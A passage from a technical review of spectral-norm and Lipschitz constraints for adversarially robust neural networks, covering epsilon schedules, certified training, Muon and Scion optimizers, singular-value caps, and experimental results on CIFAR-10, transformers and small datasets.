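The largest effects come from fine-tuning. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks pretrained in the ordinary way and trained them adversarially on new tasks. With ε fixed at 4/255, accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types began to rise only after epoch 30. They then tried a schedule that keeps ε at zero for the early epochs and raises it linearly to the target. For a Swin transformer on the aircraft images, clean accuracy rose from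 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. On dog breeds, where the fixed ε had worked better, clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7% but robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%. Raising ε gradually rescues training that would otherwise stall, but may reduce robustness where training would have worked anyway.

#### Certified training

Certified training has relied on such schedules even more heavily. *Interval bound propagation* propagates lower and upper bounds for every unit through the network and trains on the worst outcome those bounds allow. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes a standard schedule in which ε takes 150 epochs to reach its target on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, the original method no longer converged when ε rose 2.5 times faster than usual. The schedule in *How robust accuracy suffers from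 certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) holds ε at zero for some epochs, then raises it exponentially for the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that. For CIFAR-10, the first cut in the learning rate comes at epoch 120 of 160, much later than in Bietti and colleagues' runs.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) attributed much of the need for long warm-ups in certified training to the initial weights. Under a common initialization, a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs widens the intervals about 45-fold. They chose initial weights that keep the average width constant from layer to layer, added batch normalization to every layer and penalized loose bounds during the warm-up. Training on CIFAR-10 then took 160 epochs, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method, including 900 of warm-up, and produced better certified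 results than before.

In that case the intervals exploded, whereas tight spectral caps make signals vanish. But here too, a long schedule may be an inefficient way to make up for poor initialization. If so, initializing the filters to carry signals well at the final cap might make continuation unnecessary.

Tightening the cap changes the weights immediately, whereas changing ε alters only the loss. A sudden change in the cap could therefore do more harm than a sudden change in ε.

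### Letting the network's confidence set the bound

Few recent methods schedule the bound on the weights. *LipShiFT* (2025), a vision transformer built for certification, instead schedules the radius used in the training loss. Its formula raises that radius from 0 to 36/255 over the first two thirds of training. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) keep the radius of each layer's norm ball constant during training in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*. A schedule would be easy to add to some optimizers, such as Muon. As Newhouse and colleagues note, weight decay of strength λ in Muon holds the spectral norm at or below 1/λ, so slowly raising λ from 0.5 to 1 would lower the limit from 2 towards 1 without clipping.

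LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, changes the bound using feedback instead of a fixed schedule. It relies on *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated classifier, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A standard correction divides all the logits by a number T, chosen on held-out images. If the best T is above 1, the network was overconfident.

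Dividing the logits by T also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by T. After each epoch, LiST therefore finds the best value T* on a tenth of the training images, which it keeps out of the weight updates, and sets

L ← L / T*,

where L is the bound on the whole network. If L is 50 and T* is 1.1, the next bound is 45.5. The 18 layers that carry the bound share it equally, each with a norm of L^(1/18).

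Early in training, the network has low confidence on every input, so T* is below 1 and the bound rises quickly. Once the network becomes overconfident, the bound falls. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to final bounds within 3% of one another, around 34.7, or about 1.22 per layer. The process took about 2,200 epochs. Like Bietti and colleagues' schedule, LiST keeps the constraint loose early and tightens it later, but it also sets the final bound automatically.

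Chiron and colleagues trained networks with fixed bounds for about as long, so their results are the closest thing to a test of scheduling. The attack in the third column is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and certified accuracy is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Bound on the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
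| Fixed at 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| Fixed at 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| LiST, ending near 34.7 | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |

LiST ends up close to the network with a fixed bound of 32. Its certified accuracy looks higher here, but a separate comparison by the same researchers gives only 25.8% for LiST with all the training data, so there is no clear gain. The schedule is useful because it finds a calibrated bound without a search, but a fixed bound of 4 does much better on both robustness measures, though its clean accuracy is lower.

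The more important result for continuation is that the networks trained at all under fixed bounds. Even a bound of 1 from the first step gave 63.1%. These networks use orthogonal layers, which preserve the size of signals and gradients, so their success fits the view that vanishing signals stopped Bietti and colleagues' fixed-cap runs from training. The comparison is not a clean test, because the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training also differ.

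### What an ablation would need to vary

An *ablation* removes or changes one part of a method at a time to find out what that part contributes. Bietti and colleagues used each value of κ for a different purpose, so their results cannot separate the effect of the speed from that of the task. At least six comparisons seem necessary, all with the same network and the same final cap:

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
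|---|---|
| Fixed cap or shrinking cap, with the learning rate tuned for each | How much continuation helps |
| κ of 2, 10, 50 and 150 | Whether the speed matters |
| First cap of 1.2τ, 2τ or none | How loose the start has to be |
| Constant or halving learning rate, under both kinds of cap | How much of the effect comes from the learning rate |
| Random filters or filters chosen to carry signals at τ | Whether the schedule only repairs a poor start |
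| Gradual tightening or one sudden clip late in training | Whether the path between the two caps matters |

On a slow schedule such as κ = 150, the cap is still 13.5% above τ after 300 epochs, so the 11-layer bound is four times its target. Every run should therefore spend the same number of final epochs at exactly τ. Otherwise, a slow schedule could look better only because its constraint was looser.

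An experiment would also need to measure more than accuracy. The training loss and the size of each layer's gradients over the first few epochs would show directly whether a tight cap leaves the network with too little signal. The norms of the full convolutions would show whether the filters learn to compensate for the cap.

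## Enforcing the bound without a full decomposition

Projected SGD decomposes every weight matrix after every training step, which is slow on graphics processors. Newer methods avoid the decomposition. Some approximate singular-value clipping with a few matrix products, while others limit the size of each update so that the weights' spectral norms stay within the bound. Most of this work comes from research on training language models, and only a few of the experiments test robustness to attacks.

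### Polynomials of a matrix

If W = UΣVᵀ, then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner rotations cancel. The next product of this kind, WWᵀWWᵀW, equals UΣ⁵Vᵀ. A weighted sum of such products keeps the singular directions of W and applies the same polynomial to every singular value:

aW + bWWᵀW + cWWᵀWWᵀW = U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ.

Only odd powers work, because an even product such as WᵀW equals VΣ²Vᵀ, which does not contain the output directions U and has the wrong shape if W is not square.

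Weight decay is the simplest case, where the coefficient of σ is slightly below 1 and there are no higher powers. The Parseval update adds a cubic term. A polynomial that imitates clipping must stay close to min(σ, τ) over the range of the singular values.

Like the Parseval update, these polynomials suit graphics processors better than a decomposition, even when both need the same number of operations. They also work at low precision, whereas a decomposition usually needs full precision. Newhouse and colleagues ran the polynomials in a 16-bit format for their largest models and found that this slightly improved performance.

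### Soft cap, hard cap and spectral hammer

The *soft cap* of Newhouse and colleagues applies two cubic polynomials in turn, first σ − ασ³ and then σ + ασ³. The second nearly undoes the first when σ is small, because the cubic terms cancel. Multiplying out gives

σ − 3α²σ⁵ + 3α³σ⁷ − α⁴σ⁹.

The strength α depends on how much the last update could have raised the singular values. Suppose the cap is 1 and an update can raise a singular value by at most 0.1. The largest possible value is then 1.1, and α = 0.159 brings it back to 1. The same polynomial lowers 0.9 to 0.861 and 0.5 to 0.498, whereas dividing the whole matrix by 1.1 would lower 0.5 to 0.455.

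Newhouse and colleagues recompute α by solving a quartic equation whenever the learning rate changes. If α stayed at 0.159 after the learning rate had fallen to 0.001, each step would still reduce a singular value of 1 to 0.936, a much larger drop than an update could reverse. Even the recomputed α can be too strong, because they calculate it as if every update increased the spectral norm as much as possible.

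The *hard cap* aims at exact clipping. It starts from the identity

min(σ, τ) = ½(τ + σ − |τ − σ|).

To apply this to a matrix, it needs the *matrix sign*, which replaces every positive singular value by 1 and so turns W into O = UVᵀ. Let D = τO − W, which has the entries τ − σ in place of the singular values, and let S be the matrix sign of D. Then DSᵀO has |τ − σ| in their place, and the clipped matrix is

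½(τO + W − DSᵀO).

The *Newton–Schulz iteration* computes the matrix signs using a polynomial. It first shrinks the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 in four rounds. Small values take longer, and 0.01 needs ten rounds to pass 0.5. In practice, programs run a small, fixed number of rounds, so the hard cap is only approximate, and its errors can build up late in training as the learning rate falls to zero.

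The *spectral hammer* corrects only the largest singular value, σ₁. It uses power iteration to find u₁ and v₁, the output and input directions of σ₁, then adds (τ − σ₁)u₁v₁ᵀ to the matrix. The table shows what these methods do to a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5 when τ = 1.

| Method | New singular values | Spectral norm at most 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes |
| Hard cap with exact matrix signs | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes |
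| Soft cap, α set to bring 3 down to 1 | 1, 1.59, 0.50 | No |
| Spectral hammer, once | 1, 2, 0.5 | No |
| Spectral hammer, twice | 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes |

After one application of the hammer, the largest singular value is 2, so the matrix still violates the cap. A second application fixes this example, but in a real layer one update can push hundreds of singular values over the cap at once. The soft cap fails here because it is designed for small overshoots, and over a range this wide its polynomial rises above the cap before coming back down. It therefore has to start from weights inside the ball and be applied after every update.

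### Why Muon makes the cap easier to hold

*Muon* is an optimizer that developers now use to train very large language models, including recent Kimi and DeepSeek models. Like SGD with momentum, it keeps a running sum M of past gradients. It then replaces M by its matrix sign, using a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, so all the singular values of the update are close to 1. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step is

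W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηO,

where O is now the matrix sign of M. If the matrix sign is exact, ηO has spectral norm η, however large or small the gradient was. By the triangle inequality, the norm w of the weights after one step is at most

(1 − ηλ)w + η.

The weights can stop growing only when the decay cancels the largest possible update, that is, when w = (1 − ηλ)w + η, which gives w = 1/λ. A matrix with a norm of at most 1/λ stays within that bound, because (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ. If the norm starts higher, each step multiplies its excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ.

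With λ = 0.5, for example, the limit is 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, decay lowers a norm of 2 to 1.9, and the update can then raise it to at most 2. The limit does not depend on the learning rate, so it holds under any schedule as long as ηλ does not exceed 1.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, offers no comparable guarantee. It changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, but the spectral norm of the whole update depends on the pattern of signs. For a 512 by 512 matrix, the norm is about 45η if the signs are random and 512η if they form a rank-one pattern. AdamW's updates also tend to concentrate in a few singular directions, while Muon's spread over all of them. Newhouse and colleagues therefore designed the hammer for AdamW and the two caps for Muon.

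In practice, the limit of 1/λ needs a small correction because a truncated Newton–Schulz iteration can overshoot. In their transformer runs, Newhouse and colleagues chose coefficients that keep the update's singular values at or below 1.145, and they accounted for this maximum when setting the strength of the soft cap.

Without weight decay or a cap, Muon bounds only the updates. Ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could raise the norm of a weight matrix by as much as 100. A robustness guarantee depends on the final weights, so limiting each update is useful only in combination with something that limits the weights themselves.

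### Linear minimization instead of projection

*Scion*, an optimizer from 2025, reaches the same limit by another route. It is the Frank–Wolfe method with M, a running average of past gradients, in place of the gradient. For a spectral-norm ball of radius ρ, each step moves the weights a fraction γ of the way towards −ρO, the matrix in the ball that overlaps least with M:

W ← (1 − γ)W − γρO.

This is the Muon step above with γ = ηλ and ρ = 1/λ. Weight decay in Muon is therefore the same as a spectral-norm constraint of radius 1/λ, imposed through linear minimization.

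Linear minimization and projection can produce very different updates from the same gradient. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, the radius is 1, and the gradient has diagonal entries −2 and −0.1, so increasing either weight would reduce the loss. Projected SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 first moves the weights to 1.2 and 0.51, then clips them to 1 and 0.51. A Scion step with γ = 0.1, using the gradient as M, ends at 1 and 0.55. The second weight's gradient is small, so projected SGD barely moves it. Scion moves it five times as far because the matrix sign discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its directions. Scion also multiplies all the old weights by 1 − γ, including those well inside the ball.

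Scion can use a different norm for each layer. Image models commonly use the spectral norm in every layer except the last, where the limit applies to individual entries. For convolutions, Pot and colleagues point out that Scion constrains the reshaped filter matrix, not the full convolution. Scion also has an unconstrained variant, which drops the factor 1 − γ and so limits only the updates.

Pot and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Projected Scion*. It takes a step of the unconstrained variant, then clips the singular values of the new weights to a chosen range, using matrix signs instead of a decomposition. The range can include a lower bound, so the method can also keep singular values from becoming too small.

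Pot and colleagues tested whether a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wider one. On a three-layer transformer that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, the best learning rates for different widths were generally close. They also proved that the relative change in a layer's outputs from one step of Projected Scion does not grow with width. They could not prove that the step changes the outputs enough for the network to learn, because clipping may cancel a small outward step. They suggest that transferring the radius between models could help with adversarial robustness, but their experiments include no attacks.

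### Training at a fixed spectral norm

*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo et al., 2026) calls Muon "half-aligned" because it controls the updates but lets the weights drift. The paper's optimizer holds the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix at a fixed radius R, which makes weight decay unnecessary for those matrices.

Each step starts with power iteration, which finds the largest singular value of W and the corresponding singular vectors u₁ and v₁. The optimizer rescales W to norm R, then looks for the update of a given spectral norm that reduces the loss fastest without changing ‖W‖ to first order. The inner product of this update with u₁v₁ᵀ must be zero. To find this update, the algorithm adds a multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ to the momentum, takes the matrix sign of the sum, and adjusts the multiple by bisection until the inner product is zero. The next rescaling removes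 the small second-order change in the norm.

Xie and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and another with 200 layers. The method reached lower losses than AdamW and Muon and kept the activations, the numbers passed between layers, at a steady size. With AdamW, some measures of activation size grew to about 100 times their values under the spectral methods.

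As with spectral normalization, training cannot lower a layer's norm below the target. A fixed norm also does not make the product bound small by itself. R was proportional to √(outputs/inputs), and a factor of 2 gave the best loss. If vectors are measured by the root mean square of their entries, a matrix at that radius can double the size of a perturbation, so the worst case doubles with every such matrix in a chain.

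### The trade-off with accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 2,400 networks to see how much a low Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy. Two thirds were small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the rest were transformers with 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare's text. The team varied the optimizer, the constraint method, its strength and the learning rate, then compared the lowest validation loss at each level of the bound.

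Muon achieved lower losses and smaller bounds than AdamW on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, the soft cap, the hard cap and spectral normalization gave the best trade-offs when used with Muon. All three had smaller bounds than ordinary weight decay and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. With the hammer, the norms rose above their target, as the example with three singular values suggests they would. The comparison keeps only the best run at each level, and the CIFAR-10 networks all used the same random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

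Pethick found a similar pattern in certified radii. The task was artificial, with ten classes and labels supplied by a fixed "teacher" network. At 70% accuracy, networks trained with Muon under a spectral-norm constraint had a median certified radius 1.6 times that of networks trained with Adam under a limit on each weight. Adding a limit on the norm of each row increased the radius by a further factor of 1.2, because the network used gated SwiGLU layers, whose sensitivity depends on both norms. Each constraint was used with a different optimizer, so the results do not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the optimizer.

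#### Two classifiers under attack

Newhouse and colleagues attacked only one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, both of which classified about 45% of clean images correctly. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay.

These bounds compare the root mean square of the output changes with that of the input changes, so they equal the ordinary ℓ2 bounds multiplied by √(inputs/outputs). With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, that factor is about 17.5, and dividing by it gives ordinary product bounds of about 0.87 and 435. By the earlier formula for the certified radius, a margin of 1 guarantees that the label does not change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.82 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second.

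On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more gradually as the ℓ2 size of the attack increased. It gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but that probability also declined slowly, while the other network's started higher and dropped sharply.

This supports the idea that a low bound helps, but it is weak evidence for the cap itself. The two networks differ in their optimizer as well as their constraint, and Muon alone might account for some of the difference. An accuracy of 45% is also very low for CIFAR-10, on which adversarially trained networks can exceed 90% on clean images. A constraint that does not lower accuracy at 45% may lower it substantially in a network that would otherwise reach 90%.

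#### A transformer with 145 million parameters

For their largest experiment, Newhouse and colleagues modified a small language model to give it a finite Lipschitz bound. They removed its normalization layers, rescaled the attention and divided the GELU activation by its maximum slope. They also replaced each skip connection x + φ(x) with a weighted average, 23/24 of x plus 1/24 of φ(x), so that a block cannot amplify its input if its layers do not amplify theirs. They measured accuracy as the share of words or word fragments in internet text that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

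| Cap on each matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training text (billions of tokens) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | None | 39.4% | 0.7 | 148,480 |
| 1 | Spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 | 14 |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 0.7 | 71 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 | 292 |
| 8 | Spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 0.7 | 103 |
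| 16 | Spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model lost nearly half its accuracy. The constrained model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match the original. The modified model failed to train without any caps, so the caps replaced the normalization layers in keeping training stable.

The bounds are enormous because amplification compounds across blocks. With both matrices at the cap of 16, a fully connected block can amplify a change in its input 256-fold. Averaging with the skip connection reduces this factor to 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6, so twelve such blocks would give a bound of roughly 10¹³. The twelve attention blocks account for the rest, because the bound for attention grows with the size of its inputs, which in the worst case also grows with every block.

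A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to guarantee anything in practice, but it does not show that the model is sensitive, because such bounds can be very loose. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so the model was far from the worst case. But these were ordinary texts, and an attacker would look for unusual ones, so small activations on them are not evidence of robustness.

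The bound of 10 is small enough to be meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to changed words. It applies to changes in the token embeddings. Each embedding has a root mean square of at most 1, so swapping one token for another can move its embedding by up to 2 and the logits by up to 20 in the same measure. Spectral normalization also exceeded its cap by around 10% in these runs because it used only two rounds of power iteration, so a certificate would have to use the actual norms of the weights.

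Small models did better. A transformer with three blocks and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published model with twice as many blocks, although that model may have been poorly tuned.

### Muon in adversarial training

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Muon to update the weights during adversarial training. They did not clip the weights, so any limit on the norms came from weight decay. They proved the same limit as above, allowing for errors in the Newton–Schulz iteration. At their weight decay of 0.0005, that limit is about 2,200 per matrix.

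Yan and colleagues measured three kinds of network and found that the largest spectral norms lay between about 1 and 55, whichever optimizer they used. The limit was at least 40 times higher than any of these norms, so it cannot explain why they stayed small. A plain chain of 18 layers, each at the limit, would have a product bound of about 10⁶⁰. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee against unlimited growth, not as a usable certificate.

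The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack for each run's best checkpoint. The attack is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The first five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and the last was trained on ImageNet against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes.

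| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 56.0% / 22.2% | 42.4% / 7.6% | 48.4% / 19.0% |

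Muon beat AdamW everywhere in this table. It beat SGD on the two wide residual networks but lost to it on the smaller residual network, both vision transformers and ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison may be unfair to Muon, because Yan and colleagues did little tuning at that scale and Muon needed a learning rate of 0.0001, while SGD could use 1.0. For WideResNet-34-10, they also list the same three robust accuracies as results under AutoAttack. AutoAttack adds other attacks to APGD and usually lowers robust accuracy, so these results may not come from a separate test.

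Muon gained robustness faster than SGD early in training. On PreActResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together, it reached 40–44% robust accuracy by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was at 25–35%. Computing the matrix signs added little training time. WideResNet-34-20 took 52 hours 29 minutes to train, compared with 51 hours 47 minutes with SGD. However, robustness sometimes collapsed late in training. When WideResNet-34-20 was trained against both kinds of attack, its accuracy against ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the last.

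Smaller spectral norms did not always accompany greater robustness. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest norms of the three optimizers but the least robust network. That network was also worse on clean images, so poor training may be the reason. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance between the singular values matters more than their overall size. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, averaged over layers, stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW. However, they changed the optimizer, not the ratio directly, so the ratio could be a by-product of whatever made AdamW train badly.

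## What tests of robustness have found

Bietti and colleagues found that clipping singular values did not make their networks robust by itself, but it helped when combined with adversarial training. Most later experiments fit this pattern. But many of them used weak attacks, so their reports of improved robustness are less reliable than their reports of failure.

### Clipping alone and with adversarial training

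Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with random flips and crops. They trained several networks with each defence, at strengths from weak to strong. They then attacked the networks using 40-step PGD with perturbations of fixed ℓ2 sizes, a more thorough attack than the 5-step PGD in their adversarial training.

The published results are curves on which each point is one network, plotted by its clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing single networks, because a defence can often gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy. One defence is better than another if it keeps more robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

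Spectral-norm constraints and penalties did not produce robust networks on their own, but adding clipping with τ = 0.8 to ℓ2 adversarial training improved robustness. In runs with other values of τ, a smaller τ tended to reduce clean accuracy, probably because the network could no longer fit the data well. It could also improve robust accuracy against the strongest attack, which used perturbations of length 1.

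Which of the other defences worked best depended on the size of the attack. With mild regularization, a penalty on the gradient of the loss kept clean accuracy higher while improving robustness to small perturbations. With stronger regularization, adversarial training did better, because a gradient describes the loss only very close to an image. The adversarial penalty, which limits changes in the network's output instead of its loss, could help against large perturbations. It also gave some protection against ℓ∞ attacks, though it uses ℓ2 perturbations.

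This result comes from one architecture on one dataset. The caps applied only to reshaped filter matrices, so a stricter limit on the full convolutions might still work on its own.

### Stable near the data, steep in between

A network can be insensitive near every training image and very sensitive elsewhere. Suppose a network scores each point on a line, and the sign of the score decides the class. A training example at 0 has to score −1, and another at 3 has to score +1. A straight line through these two scores has a slope of 2/3.

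If the score must also stay at −1 everywhere within a distance of 1 from the first example, and at +1 within the same distance of the second, it has to rise by 2 between positions 1 and 2, so its slope there must reach at least 2. If the protected distance grows to 1.4, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the slope has to reach 10. The function's Lipschitz constant has risen fifteenfold from 2/3, yet an attacker who starts at either example and moves less than 1.4 cannot change the score.

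In Bietti and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the largest output change near 1,000 fixed training images fell while the product of the spectral norms rose. Separating whole balls around the training images may require a more complex function than separating the images themselves.

They also compared normalized margins (training margins divided by this largest output change) for networks trained with different strengths of gradient penalty. By this measure, a weak penalty looked better for small attacks and a strong penalty for large ones, and robust accuracy on test images followed the same pattern. The normalized margins were therefore a useful guide for choosing the penalty's strength.

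### Adversarial training as a local norm penalty

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes the difference between local and global control more exactly. A ReLU network is linear around an image x until a unit switches on or off, so it multiplies any small change in the input by a single matrix, the *Jacobian* J(x). This matrix is the product of the weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units set to zero. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small perturbation of x, and it can be far below the product bound.

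A perturbation εv, where v has length 1, changes the logits by εJ(x)v as long as it stays in the linear region. The largest possible change is therefore ε‖J(x)‖. If adversarial training adds the largest change in the logits to the ordinary loss L, with weight λ, then

L + λ · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ = L + λε‖J(x)‖.

Training on the worst perturbation is then the same as penalizing the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image.

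The attack also finds its direction the way power iteration does. The forward pass computes J(x)v, and computing the gradient multiplies the result by the transpose of J(x). If the attack's step is very long, projecting back onto the ball discards the old perturbation and keeps only the new direction, so each step is one round of power iteration. If the Jacobian were the earlier matrix with singular values 3 and 1, one such step from (1, 0) would find a direction with nearly the maximum stretch.

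Roth and colleagues prove the equivalence for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks under three conditions: the whole ball of allowed perturbations lies in one linear region, the step length goes to infinity, and the attack maximizes the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. Ordinary adversarial training uses moderate steps and the classification loss, so the equivalence is only approximate. The classification loss also gives more weight to logit changes that make the correct label less likely, whereas the norm weights all directions in logit space equally.

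#### Local and global penalties under attack

Roth and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network, using 10-step PGD with perturbations up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.75. The global penalty in the table is Yoshida and Miyato's, which penalizes the spectral norm of each weight matrix. Roth and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty so that the regularized networks had roughly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

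| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Almost none at length 1.75 |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | Much better than ordinary training |
| Local norm penalty | 84.6% | About the same as adversarial training |
| Global norm penalty | 81.5% | Little better than ordinary training |

The global penalty reduced clean accuracy by 12 points and added very little robustness. It left the singular values of the Jacobian almost unchanged at the 200 test images examined, while adversarial training and the local penalty reduced them strongly. Using ten rounds of power iteration per update instead of one made no difference, so a poor estimate of the norms does not explain the failure.

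Batch normalization might explain why the penalty failed in the networks Roth and colleagues tested, since it can restore the scale that a weight penalty removes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that this penalty fails in this kind of network, but weaker evidence about a hard cap on every layer.

Their other measurements support the idea that the function is flat near the data. Adversarial training made the network's units keep the same on or off state over larger distances around real images, but not around random inputs. A global constraint limits sensitivity everywhere, including in regions that contain no images, so it may prevent the steep transitions between classes that a robust classifier needs.

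A local penalty is not always clearly better, though. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, compared a local penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm with the layer-by-layer penalty. They trained five small convolutional networks with each method on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). They then attacked the networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 32/255, using PGD, TPGD (which pushes the predicted probabilities away from those for the clean image) and Square (a random search that needs no gradients).

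The local penalty resisted PGD and TPGD best on KMNIST, but no method was best across both datasets and all three attacks. The local penalty improved accuracy on unaltered images, reaching 96.61% on KMNIST, compared with 95.72% for the layer-by-layer penalty and 95.58% for weight decay. Johansson and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its average loss, not by robustness, so stronger penalties might have differed more under attack.

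Another test sampled random points at increasing distances from each image to find the nearest one where the network's label changed. For KMNIST, weight decay did about as well as the other methods on this test but protected poorly against attacks. The results probably differ because random points can miss the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

### Gains from small training sets

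Spectral-norm constraints did much better at improving accuracy on unaltered data when Bietti and colleagues trained networks on few examples. The table shows results without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. The CIFAR-10 column is for VGG-11 trained on 1,000 images, and the digits column is for a five-layer network trained on 300 handwritten digits.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Digits | Proteins |
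|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.95% | 89.32% | 0.432 |
| Clipping | 46.70% | 90.69% | 0.583 |
| Adversarial training | 44.40% | – | 0.488 |
| Adversarial training and clipping | 46.66% | – | 0.615 |
| Adversarial penalty | 45.07% | 94.17% | 0.577 |
| Adversarial penalty and clipping | 46.72% | 93.97% | 0.631 |

Each protein task was to decide whether a sequence of amino acids belongs to a given superfamily, a group of proteins with related structures. There were 102 tasks, each with 100 training sequences. Bietti and colleagues chose the settings on 51 tasks and averaged the scores over the other 51. The score, auROC50, measures how well the network ranks members of the superfamily above other proteins. Clipping alone improved the average score by 0.151 over weight decay, a much larger relative gain than on CIFAR-10. The scores may be slightly optimistic, because some test sequences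 may also have appeared in the tasks used for choosing settings, possibly with different labels.

Without augmentation, VGG-11 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 63.81% accuracy with clipping and 58.56% with weight decay. The benefit depended on the architecture. ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 images reached 37.28% with clipping and 37.09% with weight decay, and tests on ten other random subsets found no significant difference. On the digits, clipping helped far less than the adversarial penalty did.

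Combining the two kinds of control often worked best. With 5,000 augmented images, ResNet-18 reached 76.23% with clipping, 75.22% with a gradient penalty on the loss and 77.73% with both. These comparisons used 10,000 labelled images to choose the settings, which is unrealistic when labels are scarce. But clipping still beat weight decay on VGG-11, by 46.49% to 43.42%, with only 1,000 images for training and 1,000 for choosing the settings.

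The small-data gains and the weak robustness are compatible. The bound on adversarial error includes a term that shrinks as the training set grows. This term is about seven times as large with 1,000 images as with 50,000, so reducing the norm helps more when there are fewer images. A moderate reduction may prevent substantial overfitting but leave the network sensitive enough for attacks to succeed.

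### Spectral normalization in adversarial training

Adversarial training can overfit, leaving a network that resists attacks on its training images but fails against the same attacks on new ones. This gap in robustness can be much larger than the usual gap between training and test accuracy. To reduce it, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proposed normalizing the spectral norm of every layer during adversarial training. For convolutions, they normalized the full operation, with its actual stride and padding, instead of the reshaped filter matrix.

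In one study, researchers trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from three methods. The *fast gradient method* takes a single step along the gradient. It and the *projected gradient method* (PGD) used perturbations of ℓ2 length 2.44. *Wasserstein risk minimization* penalizes the length of the perturbation instead of fixing a limit. Adding spectral normalization raised accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images by 9 percentage points with the fast gradient method, 11 with PGD and 4 with Wasserstein risk minimization. The researchers also tested Inception and residual networks, and datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. Normalization helped in almost every case.

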